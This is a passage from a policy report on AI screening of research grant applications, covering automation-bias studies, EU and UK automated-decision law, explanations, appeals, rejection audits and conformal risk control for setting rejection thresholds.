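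The result about written reasons matters for the "la Caixa" Foundation, whose system can already chart which sections of a proposal raise or lower its score. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) lists a project to make the screening more explainable. Applicants deserve to know why they failed, but an explanation may also persuade the checkers to accept the model's decision whether or not it is right. The Foundation should therefore run the planted-application test both with and without explanations.

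In two other experiments from 2025, researchers planted errors in the AI's advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people simulated AI recommendations on job applicants. People chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the recommendations favoured one race, people followed that preference up to 90 per cent of the time. Reviewers who show no bias of their own can therefore still pass on a model's bias.

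In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The sample is small and diagnosis isn't grant review, but the result suggests that a training course won't be enough to keep reviewers from accepting a model's mistakes.

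### When overruling makes decisions worse

People can also err by overruling a model that was right. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore it. Introducing the test made new workers stay in the job about 15 per cent longer. But managers who more often chose lower-rated applicants over higher-rated ones hired workers who left sooner, even when the applicant pools were similar.

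If managers had overruled the test mainly because they had information it didn't capture, the workers they hired as exceptions should have stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many overrides came from bias or error. They also argue that managers weren't accepting shorter stays to get workers who were better in other ways. Their evidence is observational, and the test predicted an outcome that firms could observe within months. In grant review, whether a panel's exceptions were good choices may not be clear for ten years, if ever.

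*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks, while content creation tended to show gains. Combinations also tended to gain when the people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was better.

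That last finding is mildly encouraging for grant review for now. In the British test, Gemma agreed with a reviewer slightly less than another reviewer did, so people were probably still the better judges. As models improve, the same human check could start to make decisions worse. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the AI in them was much weaker than today's.

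Both studies also mostly concern people who could change a decision in either direction. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, checkers can only reinstate applications, so they can't wrongly reject one that the model would have passed. At worst, the direct harm is wasted time and some weak applications sent to review. The check could also do harm indirectly, if a funder accepts a weaker model or a harsher threshold because it trusts the checkers to catch the mistakes.

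Some reviewers may resist a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Funding by Algorithm* describes a test of machine learning for scoring journal articles in the UK's national research assessment. Assessors were wary of even highly accurate predictions because small errors would still shift universities' positions in the league tables. The developers also tried using only the predictions with very high certainty and having people score the remaining articles without the model. This split avoids overrides, but it would have saved only a little time, and the final recommendation was not to use the system in 2029.

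### Model alone, people alone, and both together

Before authorising a system with a human check, a funder needs results for the model alone, people alone and the two together on the same applications. Vendors often show only that people do better with the tool than without it. The meta-analysis found that this can be true even when the tool would do better alone.

The same person can't judge an application first with the model and then without it, so the funder should randomly divide its checkers into two groups and show the model's output to only one. Both groups should get the same time per application as they will have in practice. Separate experts, who don't know what the model or the checkers decided, then read the applications in full to provide the reference answers.

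These made-up results are for Model B, which flags 870 of 1,000 applications, including 10 fundable ones. A quick check by two people takes a tenth of the work of a full review. The last two columns give the total burden, measured in full reviews, counting each false rejection as equal to 10 or 50 needless reviews.

| | False rejections | Needless reviews | Cost at 10 | Cost at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
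| Model alone | 10 | 40 | 140 | 540 |
| People alone, screening quickly | 12 | 300 | 520 | 1,000 |
| Model with attentive checkers | 4 | 83 | 210 | 370 |
| Model with inattentive checkers | 10 | 83 | 270 | 670 |
| Full review of everything | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The attentive checkers reinstate 49 applications and the inattentive ones 43, so their override rates are almost the same (5.6 and 4.9 per cent). But only the attentive checkers save good applications, six in all. Their check takes as much effort as 130 needless reviews, 43 for the extra reviews and 87 for the checking, so it is worthwhile only if one false rejection is worse than about 22 needless reviews.

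The result favours **removing the human check** if the model alone meets the funder's limit on false rejections and the reviewers rescue too few good applications to justify their cost. The model must also meet that limit for each group and type of proposal, since a check that adds little on average may still rescue most of the unusual projects. The law may require human involvement whatever the result. If these conditions hold and the law lets the model reject applications alone, keeping the check would only give applicants false reassurance.

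Even if the checkers add nothing, the model may not be good enough to decide alone. If it rejects too many good applications and the checkers don't catch them, those applications will still be lost when the checkers are removed. The funder then has to fix the check or have people read the applications in full.

Comparing the two groups of checkers shows whether the human check is likely to be fixable. Suppose people who can't see the model's output reinstate 14 of 20 planted applications, and people who can see it reinstate only 5. The checkers can recognise good work, but seeing the model's flag stops them from reinstating it. The funder can then have them commit to a verdict before they see the output. There is some evidence for this approach. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that measures of this kind made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice than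 simple explanations did, although people disliked them. The funder could also require a written reason for confirming a rejection instead of for reversing one, since checkers who agree with the model usually have less to explain at the moment.

If both groups reinstate only 5 of the 20, hiding the flag won't help. The checkers may need more time, the full proposal or knowledge of the field. After any change to the process, the funder should plant a new set of applications, because the checkers will remember the old ones.

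## Check legal permission, reasons and appeal

The law may require a funder to keep human checkers even if a trial shows that they add nothing. In most cases, the European Union bans important decisions made without a person. Britain replaced that ban in February 2026 and now generally allows such decisions if the people affected can get information and a human review, and can contest the result.

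### The European ban

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. It has three exceptions:

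- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

None of these exceptions fits grant review well. The grant contract is often with the university rather than the researcher, and a funder that could have staff sort the proposals would struggle to show that automation is necessary. A public funder could use the second exception only if legislators had passed a suitable law. Consent has to be a free choice, so the funder would have to offer a human reading to anyone who refused.

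In the case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its clients made the decisions. The court found that when a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise only the bank would officially have made a decision, so the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it hadn't calculated it.

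A funder that buys scores from an outside company and rejects nearly everyone below a certain line is much like the bank. Its process may still fall under Article 22 even if it calls the score "advice", and it should secure access to the factors behind the score before signing the contract. The ruling applies less clearly when a funder runs its own model, because the same organisation then produces the score and makes the decision. But regulators may read the ruling broadly. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems that prepare decisions to credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

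Carbonell Cortés and colleagues rely on the "la Caixa" Foundation's two human checkers to comply with Article 22. This is a reasonable defence, because the checkers reinstated 38 per cent of flagged proposals in 2025, so a flag was far from certain to end in rejection. A funder whose checkers confirmed 98 per cent of rejections would find it harder to show compliance, even if its model were accurate enough to justify that rate. It would need records showing that somebody considered each file.

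### The British rules

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. The regulator described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. If an organisation makes a significant decision about someone using personal data and without meaningful human involvement, it must:

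- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it.

The old approach still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or political opinions. An organisation can base an automatic decision wholly or partly on such data only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

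Grant funders could easily break this rule by accident. Applicants sometimes explain a gap in their publications by mentioning an illness, and a model that reads the whole application will process that detail too. Deleting the explanation would leave an unexplained gap, which the model might count against the applicant. It seems safer to send these applications straight to a person.

The Act doesn't define meaningful human involvement, though a minister can do so by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator at the time, published a draft interpretation in March 2026. According to its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result before it reaches the applicant. Every decision should have this involvement. Spot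 checks aren't enough, because unchecked cases are still fully automated, and helping to design the system doesn't count as involvement.

The draft also distinguishes a system's own judgement from a simple rule that a person set in advance. Software that rejects late applications just applies the funder's deadline. A funder would seem to have a weak case for calling a pass mark the same kind of rule if a model produced the score, because the system then did the evaluation. Keyword filters like the Indian one fall somewhere between a preset rule and a system's own judgement.

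These details could change, so anyone about to authorise a system should check which version applies. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft guidance on 29 May. The final guidance was due that summer, with a statutory code of practice to follow in 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Courts will have to take the code into account. A new Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The rules still apply to a tool bought from a vendor. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is aimed at organisations that deploy outside products as well as those that build their own.

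### Whether a rejected grant counts

CRANE opened its call four months after the new British rules took effect. Whether those rules covered its rejections depends on two questions that any funder in Britain or the EU will face.

The first question is whether the decision uses personal data. A funder could remove names and CVs, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does, and argue that its model judges projects, not people. I doubt this argument would succeed. In 2017 the CJEU ruled in *Nowak* that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data, and a research proposal reveals at least as much about how its author thinks.

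The second question, whether losing a grant has a legal or similarly significant effect, is harder to answer. The ICO's examples don't include research grants, and there are good arguments on both sides.

The case against is that nobody is entitled to a grant. Most applicants lose, but they keep the legal rights they had before and can usually apply elsewhere. The money often goes to a university, where the applicant may have a permanent job either way. CRANE was offering at most £50,000 for a pilot project, which an established professor could probably do without.

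However, under the draft guidance, organisations that are unsure whether a decision is significant should consider its effect on a person's finances, employment opportunities and professional standing, among other things. A grant can affect all three. A fellowship that pays the applicant's salary is very close to a job, and automatic rejection in online recruitment is one of the GDPR's own examples of a significant decision. The existence of other funders doesn't settle the matter, because people who are refused credit online can also try another lender. The dispute in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the case in which the CJEU returned to credit scoring in 2025, began with a phone contract worth €10 a month.

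The effect of a rejection also depends on the scheme's rules. A rejection at the "la Caixa" Foundation's screening, for example, is more serious now that it bars the applicant from leading a proposal in the next round.

I think the second side has the better argument for fellowships and large grants to early-career researchers. The answer is less clear for small grants to established researchers. But one call usually attracts both kinds of applicant, and the ICO's draft advice is to apply the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation can confidently separate the people significantly affected from the rest. A British funder should follow that advice, because the safeguards are worth having anyway. The question matters more for an EU funder, because a significant effect triggers the ban.

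### The AI Act and two other models

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues conclude that their screening tool is not high-risk. This isn't an independent opinion, since the Foundation's own staff and suppliers wrote the paper, but it is plausible because the Act's list of high-risk uses has no heading for research grants. The list includes hiring, admission to education, credit scoring and access to essential public benefits. A funder should recheck the classification if the award creates a job or a place on a degree course, because an AI system that selects the winners might then come under the employment or education headings.

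Even so, the paper adopts the Act's requirement that the person overseeing a high-risk system be free to disregard or reverse its output in any particular case. Any funder with human checkers should give them the same freedom.

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments assess each system and place it on one of four impact levels. The requirements for outside review, explanation and human involvement generally become stricter as the level rises, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. In the United States, the White House budget office issued guidance in April 2025 that set one list of minimum practices for all "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. These practices include testing before use, human oversight and a way to appeal.

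The Canadian idea suits grant review better, because the same model can do much more harm in one role than in another. A funder could adopt it voluntarily, with light requirements for using a model to advise reviewers and much heavier ones for using it to reject applications or award grants.

### What funders have promised

A funder may have publicly ruled out automatic rejection even where the law permits it. In Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, seven British organisations, including UKRI, Cancer Research UK and the Royal Society, say that they "do not use generative AI tools to make funding decisions" and that human oversight underpins their final decisions.

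The same statement allows funders to use secure generative AI tools to "process" applications, without explaining what processing includes. A funder could describe an early rejection as processing because the funding decision comes later. But for the rejected applicant, the early rejection is the funding decision, and I think most applicants would read the promise that way.

The promise also covers only generative AI, which the funders define as AI that can create new content. The "la Caixa" Foundation's three models only classify proposals, so a similar system would probably fall outside the promise. This distinction makes little difference to a rejected applicant. A funder that relies on it should explain it openly, especially because the signatories have agreed to state explicitly when they go beyond the joint position.

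CRANE isn't a signatory and hasn't said whether its tool was generative, but its money came from UKRI, which is a signatory. A funder that passes money to a network running its own competition should make following the funder's AI policy a condition of the award.

Most other published rules concern reviewers. The joint statement forbids reviewers to put confidential applications into generative AI tools when writing reviews. According to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, the NIH and the Australian Research Council have also prohibited using these tools for peer review because of concerns about accuracy, confidentiality and bias. A funder with a rule like this would look inconsistent if it let a model reject applications but did not let reviewers use one to summarize them.

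### Reasons an applicant can contest

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reason for it. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the organisation must explain the particular decision, including which factors contributed to it, and can't give only a general description of how the system works. UKRI gives applicants rejected at the outline stage only general feedback, which would therefore not be enough if a model had rejected them.

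The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes an employer that did not meet the requirements because it gave a candidate no specific information about the decisions made on their application. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What rights do people have?* advises against complex accounts of algorithms or code because they make a decision harder to understand.

A useful reason refers to something in the application that the applicant can check, and to a criterion that the funder published in advance. Here are some made-up examples:

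| What the funder tells the applicant | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Your score was 3.9 and the cutoff was 4.4." | Very little, without knowing what lowered the score |
| "Other proposals were more competitive." | Nothing, without seeing the other proposals |
| "Nobody on the team can run the mass spectrometer." | Point to the page that names the technician |
| "The project is outside the call's theme of water policy." | Argue from the wording of the call that it isn't |

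The second reason may well be true. If a funder rejects the bottom half of a ranking, some applicants fail only because others did better. The funder should then give applicants their rank and their score on each criterion, so they can at least dispute its assessment of their own proposal.

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied, and that handing over a formula doesn't satisfy this. It suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues similarly aimed to tell applicants what change to the text would have stopped the models from flagging it.

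An honest reason for a rejection can be embarrassing. If adding the phrase "policy research" would have saved a proposal, the explanation is that the system matches words. Telling applicants this will also help future applicants game the system. But if a funder wants to keep a reason secret because anyone could exploit it, the system probably has a fault.

### When the written reason isn't the real one

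Large language models can write a fluent justification for almost any score. If a model gives the score before the reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the score. Asking for the reasons first helps, because the model then uses them when it generates the score. But the applicant's institution or a polished writing style can still affect the score without appearing in the reasons.

A funder can test this by correcting the supposed fault. Suppose a model rejects 100 proposals, and the stated reason is that the team lacks some skill. The funder adds a qualified person to each proposal and runs the model again. If 80 now pass, the missing skill was probably the main problem. If only 15 pass, most of the proposals would have failed anyway, and contesting the stated reason would have wasted the applicants' time. As in the name-change tests, the funder should also rerun unchanged copies.

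The test also works in the other direction. If changing only the name of the university moves a proposal below the cutoff, and the model's written reason is "limited feasibility", that reason does not give the real cause.

The "la Caixa" models don't write reasons, so the Foundation's developers tried to infer them. They had the models assess the full proposal, then each section alone, then the full text with one section missing. For each version they calculated a quality score, 1 minus the probability that the proposal belongs in the bottom class. In one published example, the score rose when they removed the section on ethical and social issues.

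This shows that the section lowered the score, but not why. The section might describe a serious ethical problem or merely use unusual wording. An applicant told only that "your ethics section counted against you" would not know what to contest.

The Foundation told its checkers that the models have no evaluation criteria and rely on statistical similarities with earlier proposals. The accurate reason for a flag is therefore something like "your proposal resembles others that reviewers scored badly", which an applicant can't refute. To give a better reason, somebody has to read the proposal and find an actual weakness, which takes up part of the time the model saved.

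Simpler methods make decisions easier to explain. A funder that uses a keyword filter can tell each applicant which words were missing, and one that uses a basic statistical model can trace how much each factor contributed. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues note that such models are preferable in extremely sensitive cases, or when the task doesn't need very high accuracy. If a simple method rejects about as few good proposals as a language model does, the funder should choose the simple method.

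### An appeal that can change the result

In their 2024 paper, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues said their major point of concern was that applicants could not contest a rejection the two checkers had confirmed. The Foundation offered no appeal against ordinary peer review either, but the researchers wanted one here because the checkers read each proposal only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the models.

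Moora raised a related problem with the Estonian Research Council's plans. A human reviewer is accountable for each assessment, must disclose any conflict of interest and can lose professional standing through misconduct. She asked how anyone could establish in administrative proceedings that an AI-influenced decision contained an error of judgement, according to ERR News. The question does not arise in the council's trial, which uses only past projects whose teams raised no objection, but it will if the council starts to use AI on live applications.

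Under the ICO's draft, the person who hears an appeal should have all the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the applicant. They also need the authority to change the decision. The organisation must act on the request within a month, or within three months if the case is complex. The funder should keep the original application, the model version and the full output so that the reviewer can reconstruct what happened.

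The timing of an appeal matters as much as the authority to decide it, because an applicant who wins after the panel has spent the budget gets no grant. The funder should either hear appeals before the panel meets or reserve some money for successful ones.

Appeals also take time, which was one of Wang and colleagues' objections to automated decisions. In the earlier example, Model B rejected 870 of 1,000 applications. If a tenth of those applicants appealed and each got a full review, the funder would need 87 reviews and would still avoid 783. If half appealed, it would need 435. A funder shouldn't reduce the number of appeals by making them difficult, because it would lose evidence about its own mistakes.

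### What reversals reveal

The *reversal rate* is the share of appeals that succeed. The ICO sensibly warns that the system may not be working properly if reviewers regularly change decisions on appeal, but a low reversal rate provides little reassurance.

Take Models A and B again. Model A wrongly rejected 40 fundable applications and Model B only 10. Suppose the funder using Model A gives vague reasons, so that applicants can't tell whether they have a case, and one in ten appeals regardless of merit. The funder using Model B gives specific reasons. Half of the wrongly rejected applicants appeal, and only one in twenty of the others. Assume that the people who hear the appeals are always right:

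| | Fundable applications wrongly rejected | Appeals | Successful appeals | Reversal rate | Mistakes nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, vague reasons | 40 | 93 | 4 | 4.3% | 36 |
| Model B, specific reasons | 10 | 48 | 5 | 10.4% | 5 |

Model B's reversal rate is more than twice as high, although it is much better and its appeals work properly. A funder that compared only the reversal rates would choose the wrong system.

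The number of mistakes that appeals uncover depends on three things:

mistakes found = wrongful rejections × share of those applicants who appeal × share of their appeals that reviewers get right

If reviewers recognised only 70 per cent of the good applications on appeal, Model B's five successes would fall to 3.5 on average, and Model A's four to 2.8. Reviewers who know that the model rejected an application may defer to that decision and recognise even fewer.

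When few people appeal, a funder could truthfully report that it had never lost an appeal even if it had wrongly rejected some applicants. If 10 applicants are wrongly rejected and each has a one-in-ten chance of appealing, there is about a 35 per cent chance that none of them will appeal.

The applicants who appeal probably aren't typical either. Established professors may know how to argue with a funder, while junior researchers may worry about seeming difficult. If early-career applicants received 40 per cent of the rejections but made only 10 per cent of the appeals, the overall reversal rate would be a poor measure of how the model treats them. The funder should publish rejections, appeals and reversals for each group. CRANE's second review avoids this problem because it covers all the applications.

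Even a single successful appeal can reveal an error that may have affected other applications. If the model misread a common kind of budget table, for instance, the funder can search the other rejected applications for the same kind of table and have people read those applications, whether or not the applicants appealed.

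## Run a trial, audit the rejections and set limits

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that applicants challenge, so the funder has to look for the others itself. It can do much of this before the model has rejected anyone, by running trials that get gradually closer to real use. Once the model is live, the funder has to keep reading some of the applications the model rejects.

### Tests on old applications

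A *retrospective test* runs the model on applications that people have already judged. It is cheap and can't harm an applicant. *Funding by Algorithm* recommends it as a starting point, since funders already hold the applications, scores and decisions.

UKRI is starting with a trial, run with the UK Metascience Unit, that will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. *Improving the funding service*, last updated on 10 September 2026, says that UKRI will introduce some of its new measures as it learns what works. It doesn't give the number of applications in the trial, the models used or the result that would count as success. A team at the Open University is doing related work with funded and unfunded UKRI applications. The team plans to simulate panels and measure consistency, turnaround time and reviewers' workload. It aimed to produce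 a blueprint for funders by October 2026.

UKRI's design compares the model with past decisions, so a disagreement doesn't show which decision was wrong. Suppose a panel considered 100 of 1,000 old applications fundable, and the model rejects 600, including 10 of those 100. UKRI could have new readers assess the 10. But the panel and the model may both have wrongly rejected some of the other 590, so the readers should also assess a random sample of those, without knowing what the panel or the model decided.

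The Estonian Research Council's test is at an earlier stage. According to ERR's *Prorektor*, the council has not decided whether to use AI in real evaluations, and its director, Kristiina Tõnnisson, described the test as testing how to test. The council chose large language models because systems developed specifically for Estonia did considerably worse. It hoped to draw its first conclusions before Christmas 2026.

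Mari Moora of the University of Tartu complained that the council's letter didn't make clear whether this was a research study, a technical check or a change to administrative procedure. She also asked whether outside companies would process the applications. Tõnnisson replied that the models run in closed environments, which partly answers that question. She also said the test should show which criteria AI handles badly. That is a reasonable aim for a preliminary exercise, but authorisation requires a pass mark that the funder sets before it sees the results.

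One of Moora's objections is that researchers may start tailoring applications to what they think an algorithm expects, ERR News reported. No retrospective test can check this, because the people who wrote the old applications had no reason to do that.

### Shadow trials

In a *shadow trial*, the model scores live applications but its output doesn't affect any decisions. The funder fixes the model, prompt and threshold before the call closes, and hides the results from staff and reviewers until the panel has finished.

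The trial tests the model on current applications, including those written with AI. Looking for false rejections also takes the least extra work during the trial, because reviewers are already reading every application. Once the model is live, checking a rejected application requires an extra review.

A single funding call is still a small test. If reviewers consider 100 applications fundable and the model would have rejected 10 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its false-rejection rate runs from about 5 to 18 per cent.

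The "la Caixa" Foundation's 2022 trial was close to this design. *Funding by Algorithm* describes the screening as highly accurate because only one of the 86 proposals it would have rejected won funding. But the programme funds 25 to 33 projects a year. If that held in 2022, 86 proposals drawn at random from the 546 would have included four or five winners on average. The screening did better than a random draw, but the numbers are too small to show how much better.

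A shadow trial can't show how applicants will write once they know a model can reject them, or how panels will behave when they see fewer applications.

### Random assignment to two procedures

A funder can measure the effect of the whole procedure by randomly assigning applications within one call to the usual process or the new one. Because the assignment is random, any consistent difference in time, cost or results comes from the procedure.

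*Funding by Algorithm* proposes a trial like this for ranking applications, with final awards and time saved as the outcomes. It calls for human oversight of every decision in both groups and explicitly does not advocate automated funding decisions. Such a trial could support an AI-assisted process, but it would not test rejection without a human check.

Counting awards is also a weak way to detect lost applications. Suppose a funder screens half of 1,000 applications with the model and half without it, and a single panel makes 100 awards without knowing how each application was screened. If the model wrongly rejects a tenth of the applications that would have won, its half gets about 47 awards instead of 50. Chance often produces a gap that size. To detect it reliably, the funder would need roughly 2,500 awards, or 25 calls of this size.

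It is much more efficient to have people read the model's rejections in full during the trial and send any good ones to the panel. This also protects the applicants in the model's half, who didn't choose to be there. The funder can still measure the time saved if it leaves this extra reading out of the count.

UKRI is also testing triage and desk rejection by its own staff, and is working on desk rejection with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland. If it ever tries AI triage on live applications, it could add another comparison by assigning some applications to staff and others to the model. This would show whether the model is any better than a quick human check.

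### A staged start

The last design gives the model real authority over a small part of the work and extends it gradually. A funder might begin with one scheme and let the model reject only the bottom 5 per cent. With 1,000 applications, that is 50 rejections, few enough for people to read every rejected application before the letters go out.

Applicants know about the model by this point, so the funder can see how they respond. But without a comparison group, the funder can't tell whether a change from last year came from the model or from a different set of applicants. Good results at one stage are also weak evidence about the next. If none of the 50 is fundable, the funder has learned nothing about the applications between the 5th and 30th percentiles, where mistakes are more likely.

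### What a clean audit shows

Once there are too many rejections to read them all, the funder needs a *random audit*, a full human review of a random sample of them. *Funding by Algorithm* calls it common practice to periodically evaluate a subset of cases without AI and compare the outcomes, but it doesn't specify how large the subset should be.

Suppose a model rejects 600 of 1,000 applications, and 100 of the 1,000 are fundable. Reviewers read 150 of the 600, chosen at random, and find none fundable. This is some evidence that the model is safe, but the 450 rejections they didn't read could still include fundable applications.

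When a sample of rejected applications contains none that are fundable, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on the fundable share of all rejected applications. If that share is *p*, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. With 150 reviews, the limit is 3/150, or 2 per cent, which is 12 of 600 rejected applications.

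The rule assumes that the sample comes from an endless supply, but here it covers a quarter of the pile. The exact calculation allows for that. If the pile contains *K* fundable applications, the chance of missing all of them is:

450/600 × 449/599 × 448/598 × …, with *K* fractions in all

Each fraction is the chance that one more fundable application is among the 450 nobody read. The product is 5.5 per cent for 10 fundable applications and 4.1 per cent for 11. At 95 per cent confidence, the audit therefore rules out 11 or more, but not 10.

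So even if 150 reviews find no mistakes, the model may still have rejected a tenth of all fundable applications. It may also have rejected none, since a tenth is an upper limit and not an estimate.

Tightening the limit gets expensive. These are the numbers of reviews needed, assuming that none of them finds a fundable application:

| Most hidden fundable applications the funder will tolerate | Reviews needed out of 600 |
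|---|---|
| 10 | 142 |
| 4 | 270 |
| 2 | 379 |
| 1 | 466 |
| 0 | 570 |

Ruling out three or more errors takes about 380 reviews, which uses up nearly two-thirds of the reading the model saved. A funder can instead spread the work over time. If it reviews 150 rejections in each of four calls and finds no errors in all 600, the rule of three puts the average error rate below 0.5 per cent, or 3 applications per call. This works only if the model and the applications stay much the same, and it limits only the average, so one of the four calls could still have had a higher error rate.

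Finding even one fundable application raises the best estimate to 4 such applications in the pile and the upper limit from 10 to 16.

A funder that wants to examine borderline cases should review them in addition to the random sample, not in place of part of it. Suppose reviewers read all 100 of the rejected applications closest to the threshold and only 50 of the other 500. They will probably find more mistakes, because mistakes are most likely near the threshold. But if they find none among the 50, the error rate among the 500 could still be as high as 6 per cent by the rule of three, or 30 wrongly rejected applications.

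### When the auditors make mistakes

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every fundable application they read, but in practice they miss some. If they recognise only 70 per cent, some of the 150 applications they judged unfundable may be fundable, and the exact limit rises from 10 to 15.

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. If they wrongly call 2 per cent of unfundable applications fundable, an audit of 150 will produce about three false alarms even when the model has made no errors. The funder can correct for both kinds of mistake:

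true share = (share called fundable − false alarm rate) / (recognition rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose reviewers call 6 of the 150 fundable, or 4 per cent. Without correcting for reviewers' errors, that implies 24 fundable applications among all the rejections. With a false alarm rate of 2 per cent and a recognition rate of 70 per cent, the true share is (0.04 − 0.02)/(0.70 − 0.02), or 2.9 per cent, which implies about 18. But if the false alarm rate were 4 per cent, the estimate would be zero.

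An audit can't establish much when its result depends so heavily on the reviewers' error rate. The funder can estimate that rate by including applications that a larger group of experts has already judged, and by having a second group of reviewers read any application the first group calls fundable. The reviewers shouldn't know which applications the model rejected.

### Letting the model decide only the clearest cases

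A funder can let the model reject some of the 600 applications rather than all or none of them. In *selective classification*, a model decides the cases where it is most certain and refers the rest to people. For triage, this means the model rejects only the lowest-scoring applications and never makes awards.

To set this up, the funder scores a set of old applications, ranks them and counts the mistakes at different cutoffs. Here are made-up results for 1,000 applications, 100 of them fundable:

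| Applications rejected | Fundable ones among them | Rejections that are correct | Fundable applications lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Lowest 300 | 2 | 99.3% | 2% |
| Lowest 600 | 10 | 98.3% | 10% |
| Lowest 800 | 30 | 96.3% | 30% |

The last column shows the harm. A vendor would probably advertise the figures in the third column, which hardly change because most of the applications are unfundable.

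Auditing is also much less work when the model rejects fewer applications. If it rejects only 100, and reviewers check 63 of them at random and find none worth funding, they can rule out with 95% confidence that three or more of the 100 were fundable.

The drawback is that few cases may be clear, as in the British test on journal articles. According to *Funding by Algorithm*, the small saving in that test didn't outweigh the bad incentive created by using journal citation rates as an input.

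A model can wrongly give a very low score to a proposal unlike any in its training data. Whatever the score, the funder should therefore send certain kinds of proposal to human reviewers, such as those in a new field or with an unusual method.

### Conformal risk control, step by step

The table gives results for one set of old applications, and the next set will differ. *Conformal risk control* is a way of choosing the cutoff that comes with a mathematical guarantee about new cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any model with a setting that can be made more or less cautious. Applied to triage, it would work like this:

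1. The funder decides the highest false-rejection rate it will accept, for example 5 per cent.
2. It collects past applications that experts judged fundable and that the developer did not use to build the model. Suppose there are 100.
3. The model scores all 100.
4. For each possible threshold, the funder counts how many of the 100 the model would reject. Call this number *k*.
5. It picks the highest threshold at which (*k* + 1) / (100 + 1) is no more than 5 per cent.

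Here *k* can be 4, because 5/101 is 4.95 per cent, but not 5, because 6/101 is 5.9 per cent. The threshold is therefore the fifth-lowest of the 100 scores, and the model rejects anything that scores below it.

This works if a new fundable application is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the 100 old ones. The model rejects it only if it lands in one of the bottom five of the 101 places, which has a chance of 5/101. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is. With a poor model, the threshold ends up so low that the model rejects very few applications of any kind.

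The general formula covers errors that come in degrees. If *B* is the largest possible loss on one case and *α* the accepted average loss, the user picks the least cautious setting for which:

*n* / (*n* + 1) × average loss on the *n* old cases + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The method needs enough old fundable applications. If there are *n* of them, 1/(*n* + 1) must be no higher than the limit, even if the model rejects none of them. A 5 per cent limit therefore requires at least 19, and a 1 per cent limit at least 99. With fewer, the procedure defaults to its most cautious setting, which here means rejecting nobody.

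*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the standard procedure can leave part of the permitted error unused, and gives a tighter version. The tighter version would gain little in this example, since 4.95 per cent is already close to 5.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average false-rejection rate over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of the 100 old applications. The rate for this funder's threshold may be above 5 per cent. In the example, about 44 per cent of possible sets of 100 applications would produce a threshold with a true rate above 5 per cent, and one set in twenty would produce one with a rate above about 9 per cent.

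Angelopoulos and colleagues' own tests show this variation. In one, a model marked the parts of medical images that showed gut polyps, and the method had to keep the average share missed to 10 per cent or less. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The overall average was within the limit, but a large minority of the splits probably exceeded it.

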